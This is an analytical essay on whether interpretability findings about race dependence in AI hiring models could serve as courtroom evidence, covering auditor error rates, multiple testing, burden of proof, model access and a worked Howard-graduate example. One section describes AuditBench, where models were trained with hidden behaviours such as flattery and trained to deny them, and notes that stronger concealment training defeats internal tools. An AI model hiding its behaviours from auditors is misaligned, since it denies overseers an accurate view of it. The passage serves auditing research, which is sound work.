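Philosophers have proposed a different criterion, for experimental design. *Who Put the I in AI* (2026) discusses when a machine's statements about itself could be evidence of its internal states. It requires researchers to identify the internal state independently of the reports they want to explain, then change that state while keeping the prompt fixed. Karvonen and Marks did something similar for hiring when they found their race directions in unrelated scenarios and left the résumés unchanged. Nguyen and Tan's learned subspace would do worse by this criterion, since they selected it for its effect on the same kind of decision they wanted to explain. The criterion doesn't replace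 an error rate, because an independent, well-designed test can still often be wrong.

### What planted dependencies can measure

Researchers can measure an auditor's error rate by training some models to use race and others not to, then checking whether the auditor can tell them apart. In the most extensive experiment of this general kind, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

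An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used another language model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue. It raised the rate to 58.0% without using the audited model's internals. Steering towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models' answers often described faults the models didn't have.

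In the group of models that was easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But they lowered it by about 4 points in models that had been trained more effectively not to confess. A court should therefore hesitate to apply an error rate from one kind of model to another.

These percentages can't be used as error rates for a race audit. None of the 14 behaviours was a dependence on race or sex, an agent could be wrong nine times and still succeed, and there were no clean models for measuring false alarms. Wang, Bau and Wallace didn't measure these error rates with the medical models they trained either. They scored how well an auditor described each bias.

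Planted dependencies may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a model on a narrow task leaves readable marks in its activations. A dependence that a model acquired gradually from billions of documents might leave no such mark.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) avoided retraining the model by inserting a hint into the prompt. It labelled the model as influenced if the probability of the hinted answer rose by more than 0.1, then trained a probe on those labels. For the Howard line, an auditor could label each résumé by whether swapping the college changed the answer, train a probe on those labels, and count its mistakes on new résumés. This would give an error rate for detecting the effect of the college, but the auditor would still have to show that the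 effect came from race.

Any such study needs many models to support a strong claim. If a method found all ten planted dependencies, its true miss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 26%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, researchers would need to find 59 out of 59. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on clean models.

### Two hundred directions and ten false discoveries

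An auditor who tries five ways of computing a direction in each of a model's 40 layers runs 200 tests. Suppose none of these directions has anything to do with the model's decisions, and the auditor calls a result significant if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. About 10 of the directions (200 × 0.05) will look significant anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, which is over 99.99%.

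Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so these tests wouldn't be independent. The expected number of false discoveries would still be ten, but they would tend to occur together. An effect that appears in ten consecutive layers may therefore be a single chance result that the auditor has counted ten times.

The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each result would need a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025, so an effect would have to be about 3.7 times its standard error instead of 2. This makes real effects harder to detect. An auditor can often do better by using half of the résumés to choose one direction and testing only that direction on the other half.

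Hai and Li ran probes on pure noise, split the same data in five different ways, and treated the results as five independent experiments. The test produced false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. After they corrected it, the rate was between 1.7% and 4.1% on data without duplicates. A less severe version of the error still produced at least one false alarm in 83% to 95% of sets of 24 tests.

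The auditor also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple testing. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) corrected within each experiment but not across experiments, reasoning that each addressed a separate question. This is defensible in research, but an opposing lawyer would want to know about every test an expert ran, including any left out of the report.

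### Who has to prove what

In US disparate treatment cases without direct evidence, courts often follow *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). A job applicant must first show that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and were rejected, and that the job then stayed open. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection, but doesn't have to prove it. The applicant can respond that the reason is a pretext, and bears the burden throughout of persuading the judge or jury that the employer discriminated.

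An internal finding would be most useful at the pretext stage. An employer might say that its model preferred applicants with more experience. That explanation would be less believable if changing only the model's representation of race changed its answer.

Disparate impact cases shift more of the burden to the employer. The claimant must prove that a particular practice caused unequal results, but the employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the traditional rule of thumb, under which a group's selection rate is initial evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the majority group's.

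Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant alleging direct or indirect discrimination must establish facts from which a court may presume it, and the employer must then prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's highest court applied this approach to a pay system that employees couldn't understand, once the figures showed that women earned less on average. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to information about the person the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything could help establish the presumption.

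National courts decide what evidence is enough, and *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) found that their standards vary across Europe. It also found judges reluctant to require statistics, although automated discrimination may be visible only in statistics. An internal finding might therefore shift the burden of proof to the employer in one country and not in another. Once it shifts, the employer has to prove that race played no part, which is the claim that internal audits support least well.

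### Getting access to the model

A US claimant can request evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. A judge can order disclosure of trade secrets to a few experts under a duty of confidentiality, so trade secrecy is not an absolute defence. But to justify the request, claimants may need to know something about the model that they can't learn without access. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this a "Catch-22".

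Disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, show how difficult it can be to get access to source code. Cen and colleagues found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 cases where someone contested access. In one, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court reasoned that published descriptions of the method were sufficient. A New Jersey court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that the program's developer had written or co-written six of the seven validation studies. The defence could also point to a similar program with a flaw that was visible in its source code but not in its documentation.

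Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another, so a claimant who can't examine a model's weights might learn as much from unlimited queries, user logs and enough computing power. They propose a test for judges that starts from the legal claim and considers proportionality and reasonable alternatives when deciding what access is needed. Their argument about replacing access seems right for disparate impact, where outcomes are central. It is less convincing for disparate treatment, because the same outputs may come from an inference about race or from a preference for prestigious colleges. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations can fit the same outputs when only some of them matter for liability.

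A claimant also needs the version of the model used in the rejection, which the vendor may have since updated or withdrawn. Judges can order a vendor to preserve that version, the prompts and the logs. They could also let the vendor keep the weights on its own computers and run tests that both sides' experts have agreed on.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. National authorities can obtain the systems' documentation and the data used to train and test them. The authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Equality bodies can obtain documentation and, if it isn't enough, ask for technical testing. The Act doesn't give rejected applicants the right to inspect a model, but they may be entitled to an explanation of its role in the decision. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but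 the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

Before using an automated hiring tool covered by New York City's Local Law 144, an employer must have an independent auditor compare selection rates or scores by sex and race, and must publish a summary. The audit must be less than a year old. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups and doesn't require anyone to examine the model's internals, so an employer can comply without learning whether the model infers race.

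### Requirements for an internal finding

The following list combines the draft note by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the criterion in *Who Put the I in AI*, and the ways probing, steering and erasure have gone wrong in experiments. No court or regulator has adopted it.

| Requirement | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Write down the claim, direction, layer and threshold before the final test, and disclose all earlier tests | Presenting a chance result from many attempts as a discovery |
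| Test the model version, prompt and job advertisement that the employer used | Assuming that a result from one setting holds in another |
| Identify the representation of race with separate texts, and check it against prestige, class and formality | Giving the wrong name to what the direction represents |
| Change that representation while the résumé stays fixed, with in-range, placebo and random-direction controls | Mistaking encoded or potential influence for actual use |
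| Compare the result with matched pairs | Mistaking a side effect of the intervention for the model's behaviour |
| Report misses and false alarms on similar models with known dependencies | Trusting a method whose reliability nobody has measured |
| For a claim of no dependence, state the smallest effect the test would probably have detected | Treating a weak test as proof of absence |
| Let the other side's experts repeat the test | Relying on the choices of someone with an interest in the result |

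Neither a developer's own check nor a request for disclosure needs to meet every requirement on the list. At trial, an expert who can't meet a requirement should explain how the error it is meant to prevent might affect the conclusion.

Testing the employer's actual job advertisement is worthwhile because its wording can greatly affect the results. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi described jobs with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", six small models recommended those jobs less strongly to women than to otherwise identical men. Words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. An audit with a neutral advertisement could miss a dependence that the employer's own wording triggers.

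### One hiring case from start to finish

Suppose an employer's screening model rejects a Black Howard graduate who applied for an information-technology job. Over the year, the model passed 60 of 400 Black applicants (15%) and 400 of 1,600 White applicants (25%) to a recruiter. The ratio of these rates is 0.6, so the graduate has initial evidence of disparate impact without any internal audit. But the graduate also wants to prove that the model used race.

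In the vendor's own check, an engineer had already tested 200 directions and found 12 significant effects, close to the ten expected by chance. That result would prove very little at trial and was a reason to repeat the test on new résumés, which the vendor never did.

The graduate's expert submits 1,000 matched pairs to a public trial version of the model. In 70 pairs, only the Georgetown version passes, and in 30, only the Howard version does. The gap is 4 percentage points, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The judge finds this enough to order the vendor to preserve the model version the employer used and run further tests on it.

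Before seeing any results, both sides' experts agree to use one race direction, computed from texts unrelated to the résumés, together with the employer's prompt and advertisement. The matched pairs give the same 4-point gap as before. Inserting the Howard résumés' representation of race into the Georgetown résumés lowers the pass rate by 2.5 points. Doing the same with prestige lowers it by 0.4 points, and with a random direction by 0.1.

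The experts also try the method on 60 models trained for the purpose. It detects 27 of the 30 that use race and wrongly flags 2 of the 30 that use only prestige. The false-alarm rate is about 7%, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 22%. The matched pairs therefore still matter, because they don't depend on the internal method being right.

The vendor replies that its own probe found no race in the activations from 300 real résumés. Only 15 of those résumés contained a racial cue, so by Hai and Li's formula even the best probe would have missed race more often than not. The judge may admit this evidence, but it deserves little weight. The vendor would have a better defence if it could show that the race direction also represents prestige. Its expert could look for evidence of this by repeating the test with colleges of equal standing.

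The employer argues that human recruiters made the decisions. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with biased AI recommendations and followed those recommendations up to 90% of the time. The employer's logs are more direct evidence because they show that recruiters never saw the applications the model rejected.

Finally, the experts rerun the graduate's own application. The probability of "Yes" is 46%, below the 50% needed to pass, but rises to 51% when they set the representation of race to its midpoint. Together with the other results, this could persuade a jury that the model rejected the graduate because of race. The graduate would still need to persuade the court that a model's use of race can be disparate treatment even if nobody intended it.
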